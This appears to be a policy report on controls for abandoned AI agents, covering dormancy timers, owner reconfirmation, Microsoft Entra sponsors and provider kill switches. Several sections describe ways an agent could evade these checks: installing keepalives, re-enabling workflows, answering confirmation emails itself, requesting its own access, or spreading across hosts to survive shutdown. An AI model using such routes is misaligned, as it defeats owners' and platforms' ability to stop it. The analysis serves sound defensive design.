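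An agent with permission to change the repository could install a keepalive tool itself. It wouldn't need any aim of its own to do this. If its instructions are to keep a daily job working and it reads that the job will stop in ten days, a keepalive is an obvious fix. GitHub seems to have objected to such tools. In the comments under Gautam Krishna R's *How to prevent GitHub from suspending your cronjob based triggers*, a user complains that GitHub disabled the author's keepalive tool, and the user plans to force a commit every 45 days instead. The author warns that automated commits may breach GitHub's terms, but another commenter doubts it. These comments are weak evidence of what GitHub permits, but they show how easily users can replace one keepalive with another.

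The tool that sends warnings takes a better approach. For a nightly job, its documentation suggests starting the warnings on day 55, which gives the owner five warnings before the deadline and time to re-enable the workflow by hand. The 60-day limit then becomes a modest test of whether anyone is reading the warnings. An agent could still pass this test, because a program can re-enable a workflow through the API, according to GitHub's *Disable and enable workflows*.

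Another GitHub rule for scheduled workflows does depend on a person, the "actor", who is the user GitHub associates with each workflow's runs. In companies that manage their employees' GitHub accounts centrally, the workflow stops if the company suspends or deletes the actor's account, but continues if the company only removes the actor from one organisation on GitHub.

An employee's departure can stop an agent that commits code every hour, which the 60-day limit could never do. But the agent stops only if the company closes the employee's account, and a death doesn't close an account by itself. When a user with write permission edits the schedule of a deactivated workflow, GitHub reactivates the workflow and makes that user the new actor. The guide doesn't limit this to humans, so an agent with its own machine account might become the actor for its own schedule.

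Both rules cover only programs that GitHub runs. MJ Rathbun ran on its operator's virtual machine and used GitHub like any other visitor, so neither rule would have affected it.

### Email and social accounts

Large consumer platforms also have inactivity rules, with much longer waiting periods. DeMarzo (2026), in *A Case Against Forever*, reports that Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL generally reserve the right to delete accounts after one to two years of complete dormancy. Apple and Meta have similar terms but rarely enforce them.

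An agent can easily keep an account from reaching "complete dormancy." Google, for example, counts reading or sending an email as activity, so an agent that sorts its owner's inbox may keep the whole account open after the owner's death, including photographs and documents the agent never accesses.

If the agent has its own mailbox, the owner's personal mailbox can expire while the agent keeps running. DeMarzo points out that people recover most of their other accounts by email, so losing an old address can leave an account that nobody can get back into, including the person who created it. For an agent account, this removes one of the few ways an heir might have taken over. Notices to the owner also start to bounce. A bounced email is weak evidence of an absent owner, because living people change addresses too, but the platform can collect it without extra work and the agent's activity can't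 prevent it. A platform could reasonably respond to a bounce by asking for a new contact and restricting the agent if it gets none.

DeMarzo argues that every major platform should delete inactive accounts, mainly because old accounts often have weak security and hold years of material that criminals can use to impersonate people. The argument is persuasive for accounts that really are idle, but deleting inactive accounts would do little about abandoned agents. One of his exceptions, for cloud storage on a paid plan, would also cover an agent's files for as long as a dead owner's card could still be charged.

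### Dormant money

Banks had to decide what counts as an owner's activity long before technology companies did. In the United States, state unclaimed-property laws require a bank to hand an account's money to the state if the owner has shown no interest in it for a set period, often three to five years. The bank first tries to contact the owner, and the owner or heirs can later claim the money from the state. Under Britain's scheme, a bank account is dormant after 15 years without a transaction by the holder or on the holder's instructions.

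These laws look for signs that the owner is still interested in the property, which is much closer to what a platform needs to know about an agent. Interest added by the bank generally doesn't count as owner activity. An automatic payment that the owner set up years ago counts in some American states but not in others. Excluding such payments is the better rule for agent accounts, since a standing order continues after its owner dies, just as an agent does.

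An agent's transactions are harder to classify than a standing order. The owner didn't choose each one but gave the agent the means to make them, so they are arguably made on the owner's instructions. A crypto exchange that receives orders through a customer's API key has little reason to treat the account as dormant. A growing number of states apply unclaimed-property law to cryptocurrency that a company holds for its customers, but a busy trading agent might prevent the waiting period from starting. If the owner keeps the coins in a wallet that no company controls, there is no company to hand them over to the state.

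Even when the law works as intended, it moves money and doesn't stop software.

### Measuring the owner

A company could already track whether an agent's owner is inactive, using records it keeps for other reasons. It could set Microsoft's workflows for human staff to disable any employee's account after 90 days without a sign-in. Rencore, which sells software for governing Microsoft systems, offers a field that counts how many of an agent's registered owners have deactivated accounts. If the invoice agent's dead owner was its only owner, the count would go from zero to one about three months after the death, no matter how many invoices the agent had sorted since. An administrator would still have to check the count and act on it.

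A dormancy timer can't detect an absent owner if the agent uses the owner's login, so the company should count only sign-ins that the agent can't make itself, such as those that need the owner's fingerprint.

The clock also fails to flag a bored owner who still signs in to work every morning. The company could instead track when the owner last opened the agent's logs or settings. That would flag the bored owner, but also the contented hydrologist, and the platform can only tell them apart by asking them.

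### The case against strict rules

In *Prevent scheduled GitHub Actions from becoming disabled*, a maintainer of several packages for the programming language Julia explains that some go months without maintenance although other people's software uses them. To keep their nightly tests running, the maintainer was considering a separate program that would perform some activity every 59 days. GitHub's rule treats a finished project much like an abandoned one, which pushes a responsible owner towards faking activity.

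A dormancy rule can also stop an important job without the right person finding out. Adoptium, a project that distributes free versions of Java, reported that GitHub had silently disabled a key job because of inactivity, and feared that a repeat might affect a future release. The team wondered whether the notices were going to someone else at the Eclipse Foundation, which hosts the project. This is quite possible, because GitHub sends notifications about a scheduled workflow to whoever last edited its schedule, and that person may have left the project years earlier.

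Exemptions are the usual answer. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Repository archiving* guide describes a daily script that archives any repository inactive for 18 months unless it is on a list of exceptions. Archiving also stops the repository's scheduled jobs. Microsoft's exclusion for seasonal agents works similarly. But an exemption can outlast the reason for it. If the accountant excludes the accounts agent and leaves the company two years later, the agent stays excluded, with no owner and no inactivity check. An exemption should have an end date and, ideally, a named person who has to renew it.

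Owners also fall ill, go to prison, take parental leave or spend six months somewhere without a connection. A dormancy timer based on the owner's activity would correctly treat all of them as absent, but their absence is perhaps not a good reason to shut down their agents. A longer waiting period protects these owners, but it also lets agents run longer after an owner dies. If an owner signs in once every 30 days and dies at a random point between two sign-ins, an average of 15 days have already passed since the last one. The agent would then run for another 75 days on average under a 90-day rule, and another 715 under a two-year rule. An owner who spends four months in hospital would lose the agent temporarily under the 90-day rule and keep it under the two-year rule.

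If a platform wrongly judges an owner to be inactive, the harm depends mostly on what it does when the dormancy period ends. A returning owner can undo a pause on the agent, but deleting the agent's files could destroy the owner's work and the only record of why the agent behaved as it did. DeMarzo suggests that Apple could delete neglected iCloud data but preserve the music and apps a customer has bought. A platform could likewise stop an agent from posting or making payments after 90 days without a sign of its owner, but keep its files and logs for several years.

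## Asking owners to confirm that they are still there

Under reconfirmation, a platform periodically asks the owner to confirm that they still want the agent, and pauses the agent if they don't answer. This is the most direct way to tell the two rainfall agents apart, because only the living hydrologist would answer. The timing of the requests doesn't depend on what the agent does, so an agent can't postpone them by staying busy, as it can with a dormancy timer.

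The control is new for agents, and Microsoft's Entra Agent ID has the best-documented version. Banks and crypto exchanges have used similar renewals for other software for years, and some have relaxed their rules because customers found the requests tiresome.

### From request to pause

Suppose a platform sends a request on 1 March and allows 14 days for a reply:

1. **Request.** The platform writes to the owner of record, names the agent, lists what it has done lately and asks whether to keep it.
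2. **Reminder.** A week later it writes again, preferably by another route, such as a text message or a note to a second contact.
3. **Grace period.** The agent keeps working until the 14 days are up, so that a short holiday or a full inbox doesn't interrupt it.
4. **Pause.** On 15 March the platform stops accepting the agent's credentials, but keeps its files, logs and settings.
5. **Resumption.** The owner proves who they are and confirms that they want the agent. The next request follows after the usual interval.

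The fourth step makes this a control because the agent has to stop if its owner doesn't reply. Companies often email customers asking them to review their settings, but they usually carry on as before if nobody replies.

Pausing an agent can also do damage. If a trading agent has borrowed money to bet on a price, cutting it off leaves the bet open with nobody managing it. An exchange could let the agent close its positions but not open new ones. A platform can simply stop a rainfall agent.

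### How long an absent owner goes unnoticed

If a platform asks every T days and allows a grace period of g days, an owner who leaves at a random time between two requests leaves T/2 days before the next one on average. The agent then runs through the grace period as well:

average delay = T/2 + g

maximum delay = T + g

If a platform sends a request every 90 days and allows a 14-day grace period, the average delay between an owner leaving and the grace period ending is 45 + 14 = 59 days, and the maximum is 104. The shortest delay is 14 days, for an owner who leaves just before a request goes out.

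| Interval | Grace period | Average delay | Maximum delay | Requests a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 days | 7 days | 22 days | 37 days | 12 |
| 60 days | 29 days | 59 days | 89 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 14 days | 59 days | 104 days | 4 |
| 180 days | 14 days | 104 days | 194 days | 2 |

Each extra day in the grace period adds a full day to the average delay, while each extra day between requests adds half a day. The second and third rows therefore have the same average delay. The 60-day schedule has a lower maximum and gives owners who are away for four weeks time to reply, but it requires two more requests a year.

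The formula assumes that active owners always answer and that owners are equally likely to leave at any point in the interval. A platform that knows when owners are likely to leave can shorten the delay by sending a request just afterwards. If a research group's grant ends on 31 March, for example, a request on 1 April cuts the delay to little more than the grace period.

An agent can cause trouble long before even the 30-day check comes due. MJ Rathbun published its attack within hours, and its operator could have answered a confirmation request anyway.

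### Owners and sponsors in Entra

Entra splits responsibility for an agent between owners and sponsors. Microsoft describes owners as the people who handle the agent's settings and credentials, so they are closer to technicians than to owners in the everyday sense. Sponsors answer for the agent's purpose.

| | Owner | Sponsor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can hold the role | A person or a software identity | A person or certain kinds of group |
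| Whether Entra requires one | No | Yes, at least one when someone creates the agent |
| Can disable the agent | Yes | Yes |
| Can re-enable it | Yes | No |

The last row reflects a September change to Microsoft's documentation, which *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) records. The restriction is inconvenient for a sponsor who returns after a long absence, but it means that a second party must re-enable the agent. That party might not be human, since an owner can be a program that manages agents without human involvement. A company that wants a human to decide whether an agent resumes should prevent such programs from re-enabling it.

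An agent can have up to 100 sponsors, of which at most five may be groups. Every member of a sponsoring group has a sponsor's rights, so the others can still act when one person leaves. But this also recreates the problem of the dissolved research group, where everyone leaves the agent to somebody else. In May, Microsoft (2026) explained that it had narrowed the kinds of group it accepts because administrators need a quick and reliable answer to the question "who is responsible for this agent?" Administrators can look up a sponsor's name, but that person may have left.

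The named sponsor is often whoever created the agent, because Entra normally assigns that person when they create an agent through an application and don't choose a sponsor. According to the software consultancy Simform, every new agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio has needed an Entra identity since July 2026 and gets it before publication, so even an abandoned draft has a sponsor.

### Microsoft's lifecycle policies

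In May 2026, a customer asked Microsoft's staff whether there was a policy to "reverify you are still using your agent periodically". Microsoft replied that companies could require sponsors or owners to review their agents, but that the reviews were manual for now and more automation would follow.

The automated version has since been released as a preview. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an administrator can write a lifecycle policy that can combine periodic reconfirmation, inactivity monitoring, a minimum number of sponsors, notifications, grace periods and an enforcement action. A technical reference, *LifecyclePolicies AgentId.ReadWrite.All*, calls the reconfirmation requirement a "periodic attestation rule". Such a policy can cover every step from requesting confirmation to pausing the agent, provided that the administrator chooses an enforcement action that stops the agent.

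The minimum number of sponsors is a sensible addition, because two people are less likely than one to leave in the same quarter. It helps only if both are still there. Rencore counts deactivated accounts among sponsors as well as owners, which suggests that departed sponsors can stay on the list, so an agent with two listed sponsors may have none who can sign in.

Entra also has an established control that works much like reconfirmation, though it applies to an agent's access rather than the agent itself. An access package is a bundle of permissions that can have an end date. As that date approaches, Microsoft notifies the sponsor, who can request an extension, which may need approval. If the sponsor does nothing, the agent loses the access.

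This is the right default, but it has one large gap because agents can request access packages for themselves programmatically. If a company's policy doesn't require a human approver, an agent whose sponsor has died might lose its access and then regain it by submitting a request.

### When a sponsor leaves

Reconfirmation is less important if a company replaces each departing sponsor immediately. Microsoft Entra can transfer a departing sponsor's agents to their manager, but Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether this happens automatically.

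Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* lists "automatic sponsor transfer" as a standard behaviour, and the governance overview also says the transfer is automatic. Workshop guidance in Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* adds that if a company sets up nothing, its agents will still "silently transfer" to the manager, and nobody will be notified.

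The operating instructions describe a narrower arrangement, in which an administrator has to create a lifecycle workflow and include the task that transfers sponsorships. A lifecycle workflow is a set of tasks that Entra runs when an employee joins, moves or leaves. According to Microsoft's *Lifecycle Workflow built-in tasks*, the transfer task finds every agent the leaver sponsors and replaces the leaver with their manager as sponsor. Microsoft offers ready-made templates containing the task only to customers with an Agent 365 licence.

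The operating instructions are the better guide. They explain what performs the transfer and what it needs, and Microsoft would have had little reason to build a transfer task if Entra already made the transfer everywhere. The task also appears to be the newer arrangement, since an earlier version of Microsoft's instructions listed only two tasks, both of which send emails. "Automatic" most plausibly means that once an administrator has set up the workflow, nobody has to start the transfer by hand. The workshop guidance can't be reconciled with that reading, so a cautious company would test the transfer with a dummy sponsor and, until then, assume that it doesn't happen without a workflow.

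The documentation is clearer about employees with no recorded manager. The transfer task requires a manager, a condition Microsoft repeats in its reference for programmers, and Simform notes that Microsoft documents no fallback. In Simform's example, a finance manager builds an agent in March and leaves in September. Her manager field has been blank since the head of department left in June, so the agent keeps running under a former employee's name. The same would presumably happen to agents sponsored by a chief executive, who usually has no manager to inherit them.

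A fallback contact wouldn't be hard to add. Microsoft already lets administrators name one for notices about idle agents, and its shared workgroups have had a similar option for years. UiPath's *Create Lifecycle Policy*, a guide to automating the expiry of those groups, includes a setting for addresses to notify when a group has no owner.

The workflow also depends on someone recording the departure. By default, the leaver template runs on the leaving date in the employee's record. If a sponsor dies, the transfer waits until somebody enters a date. A sponsor who stays in the job but stops caring about the agent has no leaving date, so periodic reconfirmation is the only part of Microsoft's system likely to reveal the problem.

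### The manager who doesn't know

A manager who has unknowingly inherited an agent might answer a notice from the platform, but isn't an active owner because they aren't checking on the agent. The agent is therefore abandoned for now. This is still much better than when an agent's only contact is dead, because the platform can reach the manager, who has the authority to stop the agent.

Telling the manager isn't quite enough. Microsoft promises "human acknowledgment" of each change of sponsor in its workshop guidance, but the task it relies on emails the manager without waiting for a reply. The sample email tells managers that they "have taken over" a colleague's sponsorships but doesn't explain what the agents do, and a busy manager could file it with the rest of the leaver's paperwork.

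A manager who responds may still know very little about the agent. Most people would probably agree to keep something called "recon-helper-2", because stopping it might break the month-end accounts and leaving it alone seems harmless. The task also transfers all of a leaver's agents at once. When the manager leaves, their own agents and those they inherited go to the manager above. After two or three departures, a director could be the sponsor of dozens of agents built by people they never met.

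The obvious remedy is to ask the manager for the first confirmation when the agent is transferred, and to pause the agent if the manager doesn't give it. Microsoft's *Configure and Apply Agent Lifecycle Management* recommends something similar, a new review whenever an agent is transferred. A co-sponsor who has worked with the agent would often be a better person to take it over than the manager. Microsoft's workflow can email the co-sponsors about the change, but the transfer task still adds the manager.

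### What open banking changed

Open banking lets a budgeting app read a customer's bank accounts through an interface the bank provides. The app can collect data up to four times a day without the customer present, so European regulators had to decide how long that access should last without any sign of the customer.

Under the EU's original rules, a bank could skip a fresh login only if the customer had passed strong authentication in the previous 90 days. Strong authentication means two independent proofs, such as a password and a phone. Banks didn't have to offer this exemption, and some asked for logins more often. A customer with accounts at four banks could face four logins every three months, and app companies complained that people gave up and lost the service. In July 2023 the EU raised the interval to 180 days and required banks to honour it unless they had grounds to suspect fraud.

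The UK had tackled the same complaint differently. In 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority stopped requiring customers to log in at the bank again every 90 days. Instead, the company behind the app had to ask them every 90 days whether they still agreed to share their data, and stop collecting it if they didn't confirm. Customers could then confirm access for all their banks in one place.

Both changes were meant to help living customers, but they also weakened the test for absent ones. With no grace period, the delay formula gives the EU an average delay of 45 days before the change and 90 after it. The UK kept its average at 45 days but made the party that wants continued access responsible for asking the customer to confirm. This is tolerable when that party is a regulated company that could lose its licence. A platform that copied the arrangement for agents would let the agent, or the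 software around it, report that its owner still approves.

### Exchange keys that expire

Crypto exchanges set expiry dates on the API keys that trading programs use. As of 2025, Bybit expired API keys after three months unless the customer had tied them to a fixed IP address. OKX deleted trading keys without a fixed IP address after 14 days without use, so its rule wouldn't stop an agent that kept trading.

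Bybit's rule is the more useful of the two against abandoned agents, because it applies however often the key is used. The average delay would be about 45 days, again with no grace period. But the exemption covers many of the agents most likely to keep running after their owners are gone. A rented server usually has a fixed address, and a careful owner ties the key to it so that a thief can't use the key from anywhere else. The exchange is right to reward that precaution, but tying a key to an address doesn't show that the owner is still there.

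### A reply the agent can't give

Like any other notice, a reconfirmation request may reach an inbox that the agent manages. A message such as "Do you still need this service? Click here to keep it" looks routine, and an agent that produces a daily report could click the link as an ordinary way to keep the report going, just as it could install a keepalive tool.

Rewording the request won't help much. Neither will asking about the agent's purpose, history or recent work, because the agent can answer better than its owner can, and much better than a manager who has just inherited it. A code sent by email fails for the same reason as a link. A click in a browser where the owner is already signed in is no better if the agent can control that browser.

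Confirming has to require something that only the person has. A passkey that unlocks with a fingerprint or a hardware key that someone has to touch would work, provided that the owner registered it at the start and the agent has no other way to confirm. A face scan would work only if the platform also checked that it was the right person. In Entra, a company should send its requests to sponsors who sign in with one of these methods, rather than to owners, because an Entra owner may itself be a program.

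People lose phones, so owners need a way to replace a lost passkey. If the replacement link goes to the agent's inbox, the agent can use it too. Recovery could instead go through a second person whom the owner named in advance. The platform could also ask that person about an owner who never comes back.

Owners will be tempted to automate their confirmations, just as GitHub's users automated their dummy commits. Somebody who has 30 agents and can write scripts would rather do that than touch a key four times a year for each agent. Requiring a physical touch makes automation harder, but it doesn't ensure that the owner reads the request first. A confirmation is therefore good evidence that the owner is alive and reachable, but rather weak evidence that they know what the agent has been doing.

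### Request fatigue

The number of confirmation requests grows with the number of agents, while the number of people to answer them stays about the same. Simform reports that Microsoft's Agent 365 had nearly 40 million registered agents two months after its launch. Sending one request per agent every 90 days would produce about 160 million requests a year. A sponsor with 200 agents would get more than two a day and would presumably soon stop reading them.

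The number of mistaken pauses grows in the same way. A company with 1,000 agents and a 90-day interval would send about 4,060 requests a year. If active owners missed 5% of these, even after reminders, the company would pause about 200 agents a year that somebody still wanted. Doubling the interval to 180 days would halve the mistaken pauses to about 100, but raise the average delay after an owner actually leaves from 59 days to 104.

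Putting all of a sponsor's agents on one page cuts the number of messages, but it also makes it easy for the sponsor to tick every box, and a "keep all" button would be little better than not asking. Varying the interval with the harm an agent could do would be better. An agent that moves money or writes to strangers might need confirmation every 30 days, and one that drafts internal summaries once a year. Unpublished draft agents could expire automatically, which would remove many requests that no one has a reason to answer.

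A platform can also skip the request when an owner has just shown that they are there. If an owner unlocks the agent's settings with a fingerprint on 20 February, a request on 1 March adds almost nothing, and the platform could start the next 90 days from 20 February. Microsoft already does something similar for its shared workgroups, renewing a group automatically if people are using it. For agents, as with dormancy timers, only actions that need the person should count as confirmation.

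## How providers shut an agent account down

If an owner doesn't answer a confirmation request, or an agent breaks a platform's rules, some company still has to stop the agent. A kill switch is any means a provider has of stopping an agent immediately. Each provider has one for the part of the agent it supplies, but few treat an owner's absence as a reason to use it. They mostly act on complaints, unpaid bills, breaches of their terms and signs of hijacking, and a quiet abandoned agent may involve none of these.

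### What each provider can stop

| Provider | What it switches off | Usual triggers | What keeps running |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | The API key or the customer's account | Misuse, a leaked key, an unpaid bill | The machine, the scheduler and any other model |
| Identity provider | New tokens for the agent | An administrator's decision, a high risk score | The program, and accounts that use other logins |
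| Cloud host | Machines and storage | Mining, malware, phishing, an unpaid bill | Profiles, wallets and copies on other machines |
| Payment firm or stablecoin issuer | The ability to move money | A court order, sanctions, suspected fraud | Anything already paid for |
| Social platform | A profile, sometimes with linked profiles | Reports from users, spam detection | Everything except activity on that platform |

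Most of these methods take effect within minutes once the provider decides to act. The decision can take far longer, because it may depend on someone filing a complaint and someone else reading it.

When a model provider revokes an API key, the agent's next request fails, but the machine and scheduler keep running, as they do when the account reaches a spending cap. In November, after a developer's complaint about losing his whole Google account went viral, Google said that misusing its Gemini models disables only that service, and only after a warning (Sharma, 2026, *A Google account ban just went viral*). This is reasonable, since few people would risk losing their email and photographs to try a coding tool. But if the owner has died, nobody reads the warning, and the agent loses Gemini but keeps any Gmail address it has.

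A social platform's suspension can affect more than one account. X threatens to suspend accounts associated with a rule-breaking bot, and Meta may act against a person's Facebook and Instagram accounts together. Neither action stops the agent's program, which might keep trying for months to post to a profile that no longer exists.

### Freezing an agent's money

A bank or crypto exchange can freeze a balance by changing its own records. The issuer of a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar, can freeze money even if the customer holds the only key to the wallet. Circle, which issues USDC, and Tether, which issues USDT, can each add a wallet's address to a blocklist in the program that runs the currency. An address on Circle's blocklist can't send or receive USDC. On the Ethereum blockchain, Tether's blocklist stops an address from sending USDT but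 not from receiving it, so a frozen agent could keep earning money that it can't spend.

Circle generally freezes an address to comply with the law or to protect its network. Tether also often acts on requests from police, and it can destroy frozen coins and issue replacements, for example to the victim of a theft. A freeze takes only as long as a blockchain transaction. However, Tether has needed several publicly visible approvals before a freeze, which gave some people time to move their money.

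Neither company freezes an address because its owner has died, and a freeze covers only the issuer's own currency. An agent whose USDC is frozen can still spend any ether, Ethereum's own currency, that it holds. An agent with nothing left to spend keeps running until a bill comes due, which could take months if it has paid for its server in advance.

### Suspending the machine

A cloud host usually has the most power to stop an agent, because the agent can't run at all without a machine. Google Cloud warns customers about signs of abuse such as leaked credentials, cryptocurrency mining and phishing. Google may suspend the project if the customer doesn't fix the problem, or without warning in a security emergency. Suspension shuts down the project's workloads, according to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, and the owner gets an email that explains how to appeal. If Google suspends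 a billing account, for instance over missed payments, every resource attached to that account stops.

Amazon's terms address missing owners slightly more directly. Under its June 2026 customer agreement, AWS may suspend a customer immediately upon notice for creating a security risk, materially breaching the agreement or not paying. It may also suspend a customer that has stopped operating in the ordinary course or is dissolving. Those last grounds would cover a defunct start-up whose agent is still running, but they are a poor fit for a hobbyist who has died. In either case, AWS would first have to learn that the owner was gone.

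Google considers a project orphaned if it has no owner left on record, for example because someone deleted the owner's Google account. It marks orphaned projects for deletion immediately, unless they have API activity in their logs or are linked to a billing account. A busy agent that pays for its machine will normally meet at least one of these exceptions, so the procedure removes idle projects but leaves active ones running.

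If Google suspends the account of a project's only owner, it also suspends the project. Suspending a dead owner's Google account would therefore stop the agent, but deleting the account might not.

Google's support staff use a much better test, but only when someone asks to recover a project they can't access. They write to all registered owners at their primary, secondary and alternate addresses, wait at least three business days after each attempt, up to a week in total, and treat the project as orphaned if nobody answers. The applicant then has to prove a right to the project. With this test, staff would probably identify the dead owner's rainfall agent within a week, unless the agent itself answered the emails.

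### Disabling one agent or a whole blueprint

An identity provider such as Microsoft's Entra can restrict an agent without running it. It issues the tokens that the agent presents to email, file storage and other services, and it can stop issuing them.

Companies create Entra agents from a blueprint, a template that also holds the agents' credentials. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) describes how an agent logs in:

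1. The program sends Entra the blueprint's credential, names the agent it wants to act as, and receives a token for the blueprint.
2. It exchanges that token for a second one, which belongs to the agent.
3. It presents the second token to a service, such as Microsoft Graph, the interface to a company's mail, files and calendars.

The agents have no credentials of their own. One blueprint can have up to 250 agents in each tenant, which is Microsoft's word for an organisation's own Entra directory. Microsoft lets administrators stop agents at three levels:

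| What the administrator disables | What stops | What may continue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One agent identity | New tokens for that agent | Every other agent from the blueprint |
| The blueprint | New tokens for all its agents, and the creation of more | Agents from other blueprints |
| All agent identities in the tenant, through an access policy | New tokens for agents that log in as themselves | Agents acting on behalf of signed-in users, and older agents registered as ordinary apps |

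Disabling an agent's identity is enough if the agent is merely abandoned. But a thief who has the blueprint's credential could still act as any of the other agents. Disabling the blueprint stops the thief, but it could also stop 249 agents that people still need. It can also affect other companies, because a software vendor's blueprint may serve many customers. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, the button for such blueprints now reads "Disable in all tenants", and Microsoft warns that agents elsewhere may fail. Google Cloud customers face a similar choice when several programs share a login. Disabling the login cuts off access immediately but interrupts every workload that uses it, according to EconoTimes' *Railway Issues Guidance for Potentially Exposed Google Cloud Keys* (2026).

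The tenant-wide block doesn't cover agents with their own user accounts or agents that employees sign in to. Each of these groups needs a separate policy, according to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*. Microsoft's instructions create all three policies in "report-only" mode, which records what a policy would have blocked without blocking it. This is good practice for testing, but the policies block nothing until an administrator turns them on. Microsoft also cautions that a blanket ban on agent identities may lead teams to use ordinary software accounts instead, which are harder to recognise as agents.

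Entra can also block an agent automatically. Microsoft scores agents for risk based on signs such as a spike in sign-ins or access to unfamiliar resources, and a company can set a policy that blocks any agent with a high score. An abandoned agent that does the same work every night shows few of these signs, though a careless hijacker might trigger them.

### Tokens that outlive the shutdown

Disabling a blueprint immediately stops its agents from getting new tokens, but an agent may already hold one that still works. Simons (2025), the departing head of Microsoft's identity business, made a broader claim in the blog post *Surfing the AI Wave*, writing that disabling a blueprint "instantly shuts down all associated agents".

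Access tokens normally last 60 to 90 minutes, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026). If an agent receives a 60-minute token at 9:55 and an administrator disables the agent at 10:00, it can keep working until 10:55. An agent that sends an email every ten seconds could send another 330 emails in that time.

Microsoft partly closes this gap with its version of continuous access evaluation, which lets services reject a token before it expires. For human users of services such as Exchange and Teams, this works in near real time, though Microsoft allows for a delay of up to 15 minutes. For software accounts, it covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, and only if the developer has opted in, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*. Agent identities are a kind of software account, so they probably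 have the same limits.

Continuous evaluation is the faster method, but it lets tokens last longer. *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2026) explains that a token can last up to 28 hours because the service relies on notices from Entra instead of waiting for the token to expire. If a notice goes missing, the agent could have most of a day to act instead of an hour.

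### Half-closed agents

An Entra agent can have a user account in addition to its identity, which lets it have a mailbox and join Teams chats. If an administrator turns off only the user account, the agent stops answering messages and may seem to be shut down, but its identity can still get tokens and use any permissions it holds directly, for instance to read files or change records. Rencore's *Policies for Microsoft Agent 365* calls this a "half-decommissioned agent" and offers an automatic check for it. Rencore has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells the check, but the risk follows from Microsoft's separation of the identity from the user account.

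An agent that is only partly shut down is arguably worse than one left running. Colleagues can no longer write to it and have good reason to think it is gone, so they are less likely to suspect it when records start to change.

Rencore also checks for agents that Microsoft has disabled for suspected abuse but the customer has left enabled. Rencore says such an agent can still get tokens until the customer disables it too. If so, Microsoft may not be able to shut the agent down alone, and the sponsor who should disable it for the customer may have left.

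### Agents that use several providers

Consider again the agent that costs $8 a day and pays for one virtual machine and two model providers. If it can switch between the models, it keeps running as long as

machine ∧ (model A ∨ model B)

is true, meaning that it has its machine and at least one of the models. Suppose each provider has a 10% chance of shutting it down in a given month, independently of the others. With only one model provider, the agent would have a 19% chance of stopping. The second reduces that to about 11%, and a working copy on a second cloud host would reduce it to about 2%.

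Shutdowns by different providers aren't independent in practice, because a victim might complain to every provider at once. But victims usually don't know who the providers are. A complaint to GitHub about MJ Rathbun, for example, would not have reached any of the companies that supplied its models.

Running an agent on several hosts doesn't protect it from a suspension if every copy depends on a component at one host. In May, Google Cloud suspended Railway, which hosts customers' software on several clouds. TechRadar's *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* (2026) reports that Railway's workloads on other clouds kept running for around 15 minutes and then failed too, because the system that directed traffic to them was on Google. An agent with copies on three hosts but a scheduler on only one could fail in the same way if the scheduler's host suspended it.

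Providers could stop more of an agent's activity if they told each other when they suspended it, and the technical channel for doing so exists. Microsoft's continuous evaluation uses the Shared Signals Framework, an open standard that lets separate systems send each other security events in near real time, as Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) describes. The framework works well between an identity provider and the services that accept its logins, because both can identify the account involved.

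GitHub, a cloud host and a stablecoin issuer don't share an account for the agent. To coordinate a shutdown, they would need a shared identifier for it, such as the binding credentials that Ramil and colleagues propose, and most agents don't have one. They would also have to agree on what a notice means. A host's suspension of an agent over an unpaid bill isn't evidence about the agent's posts on a social platform, but a report that someone has stolen the agent's keys should matter to every provider.

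Providers would need proof of who sent each notice, or anyone could shut down a rival's agent with a forged one. Privacy law may restrict what they can share about the owner. A provider that suspends an agent by mistake would have to send a correction that the others act on just as quickly. It would probably be safest to treat a notice as a reason to ask the owner for confirmation, so that one provider's error doesn't close the agent's accounts with the others.

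### Pausing and deleting

A provider can often choose between pausing an account and deleting it. As with dormant accounts, a pause is safer because it preserves the evidence and leaves time to object. How long someone has to undo either one depends on the provider:

| Action | How long someone can undo it |
| --- | --- |
| Disabling an Entra agent | Until someone deletes the agent |
| Deleting an Entra agent | 30 days |
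| Suspending a Google Cloud project | Nine months, then about 30 days until full deletion |
| Suspending an AWS account for unpaid bills | 90 days until AWS closes it, with permanent termination after 150 |

The AWS figures come from AWS's *My account is suspended, and I want to regain access*. Its customer agreement allows a faster termination if the customer hasn't fixed the cause of a suspension within 30 days. AWS may then terminate the account immediately, and its usual promise not to delete the customer's data for another 30 days doesn't apply. An absent owner can't fix the cause, so the evidence could disappear about a month after the agent stopped.

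When an administrator deletes a blueprint in Entra, a background task deletes its agents, which Microsoft says may take hours or days. After the task has run, restoring the blueprint doesn't restore the agents. Someone has to restore them one at a time, up to 250 in each tenant. Microsoft therefore recommends disabling a blueprint while investigating a problem and deleting it only to retire it permanently.

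Re-enabling a disabled Entra agent restores its access, so if the agent was disabled because someone stole its credentials, the company should replace them first. Evidence can also expire while the agent is disabled, because Entra shows the details of a risk detection for only 90 days. A platform that expects a long pause should copy the relevant logs on the first day.

### Wrongful suspensions

The strongest argument against using these switches freely is that providers often make mistakes. In March, Meta said it would give AI more responsibility for deciding which accounts break its rules and for handling appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes the case of Camille Hanson, who ran an English-teaching business with her husband. She learned that month that Meta had flagged her Facebook and Instagram accounts, which had nearly a million followers,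 for deletion. She appealed, and a week later Meta refused and told her she could not ask for another review.

More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a human review appeals. Meta says that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations, and that the five bans raised by the New York Times came from older tools. These claims may well be true, but they don't show how many people Meta still bans by mistake, or whether its appeals find those mistakes. Even a small error rate affects many people when a platform removes accounts on the scale that X does. If X had been wrong about 1% of the 42,000 accounts in its July sweep, it would have suspended 420 accounts unfairly.

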